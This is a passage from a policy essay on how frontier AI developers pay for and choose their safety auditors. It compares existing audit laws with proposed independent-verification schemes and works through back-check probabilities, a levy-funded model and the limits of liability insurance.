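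Most of the newer American proposals would have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) compete to certify developers against safety outcomes set by the state. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy analyst Dean Ball has argued for a version called "private governance". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that opposes the idea as it stands, fairly sets out the argument that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that a rule written this year may be useless by next year. Private verifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would give them a reason to keep improving their methods.

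New York's experience offers some support for this. The city's rules prescribed one calculation, so auditors kept reporting the share of each group that scored above the median, even though employers interviewed only the top few applicants. An IVO required to prevent unfair hiring, but free to choose its tests, could have looked at who got interviews.

The table compares the two laws already in operation with three IVO schemes, using AI Frontiers' account of the latter.

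| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work | What the audited company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employer or vendor | Employer or vendor | City department reads some published summaries | Permission to use the tool |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | Regulators can examine the report and investigate the platform | Compliance with a legal duty |
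| Connecticut, IVO pilot enacted in spring 2026 | Typically the developer, from up to five approved IVOs | Typically the developer | State consumer-protection department approves the IVOs | Help in court, short of full protection |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026 | Typically the developer, from licensed IVOs | Typically the developer | IVOs report to federal overseers | Compliance with a legal duty |
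| California, SB 813, which failed in 2026 | Typically the developer | Typically the developer | State attorney general accredits the private body | A shield against some lawsuits |

The first two columns hardly change from row to row. Against the Gujarat checklist, none of these designs takes the choice of auditor away from the company or pays the auditor from a central pool. The last column varies more, which matters because it determines how much a company gains from a lenient auditor. In New York, a favourable audit mostly saves an employer some embarrassment. Under SB 813, a certificate could have protected a developer from an enormous damages claim, so developers would have had good reason to seek out the verifier most likely to grant one.

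AI Frontiers' central objection is that a developer choosing its own verifier may want an easy pass. The driver of a smoky car in New York State may have the same motive when choosing a garage. Supporters of IVOs can reply that the garages' customers had little or no reason to worry about the state closing the garage, whereas a verifier that certified a dangerous developer could lose the licence on which its whole business depends.

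How much that threat is worth depends on the odds of being caught. Suppose a reputation for leniency brings an IVO an extra $2 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million. Leniency pays unless the yearly chance of losing the licence is above 10 per cent. Now suppose officials repeat one audit in ten, and each repeat has an even chance of exposing a lenient one. Every audit then carries a 5 per cent risk, and over n audits in a year the IVO's chance of being caught is

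1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance is 64 per cent with 20 clients, which would make leniency foolish, but just under 10 per cent with two, which makes it slightly profitable. Two is the more realistic number because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If officials repeated one audit in five, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, the chance for an IVO with two clients would rise to 19 per cent.

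Back-checks are therefore more important for frontier developers than for factories, and also harder to do. The government would need people who can repeat a frontier evaluation, and a developer willing or obliged to let them in. It would also have to be willing to revoke licences. If Connecticut approves five IVOs and revokes one licence, it loses a fifth of its verifiers and casts doubt on every certificate that the IVO issued. Officials may decide to send a written warning instead.

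### Other ways to pay

The most direct remedy would be to copy Gujarat's scheme. Frontier developers would pay a levy into a fund, and a public body would use it to hire auditors and assign them. Developers would still pay for audits but could no longer use payment to reward or punish auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which called for urgent work on payment, was right to treat the question as unsettled, because a levy has problems too. So few people can audit a frontier model that the body might have only two candidates, and one may have worked for the developer. The body may also come under pressure to buy cheap audits.

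AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to buy cover for the harm their models might cause, and insurers would assess the risk before setting a price. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the resulting claims, whereas an auditor who makes the same mistake keeps the fee. If a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected cost is $10 million a year. An insurer that puts the chance at half a per cent and charges $5 million will lose $5 million a year on average, before its other expenses. Of these proposals, this is the closest to the accuracy pay in Gujarat, and it does not need a second team to check the insurer's estimate, because the claims will eventually show whether it was right.

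Insurers are good at pricing car crashes because there are so many of them. If a serious AI accident happens only once in 20 years, though, an insurer can undercharge for a long time before it faces a large claim, and meanwhile win business from more careful rivals and report excellent profits. Developers would still choose their insurers, and might well choose the one that asked the fewest questions.

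Very large disasters are a worse problem, because the policy limit caps the insurer's loss. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and the policy pays out at most $1 billion. The expected harm to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million, so it has about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to find the danger. Raising the limit helps only up to the value of the insurer's assets. Insurance therefore suits moderate and fairly frequent harms, such as fraud or damaged computer systems, much better than the catastrophes that frontier evaluations are mostly designed to detect.

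It also fits badly with the legal protection offered to certified developers. An insurer cares about safety because a court may order its client to pay damages. Under a law like SB 813, a certificate would have blocked some claims for damages, giving the insurer a reason to care about the certificate rather than safety.
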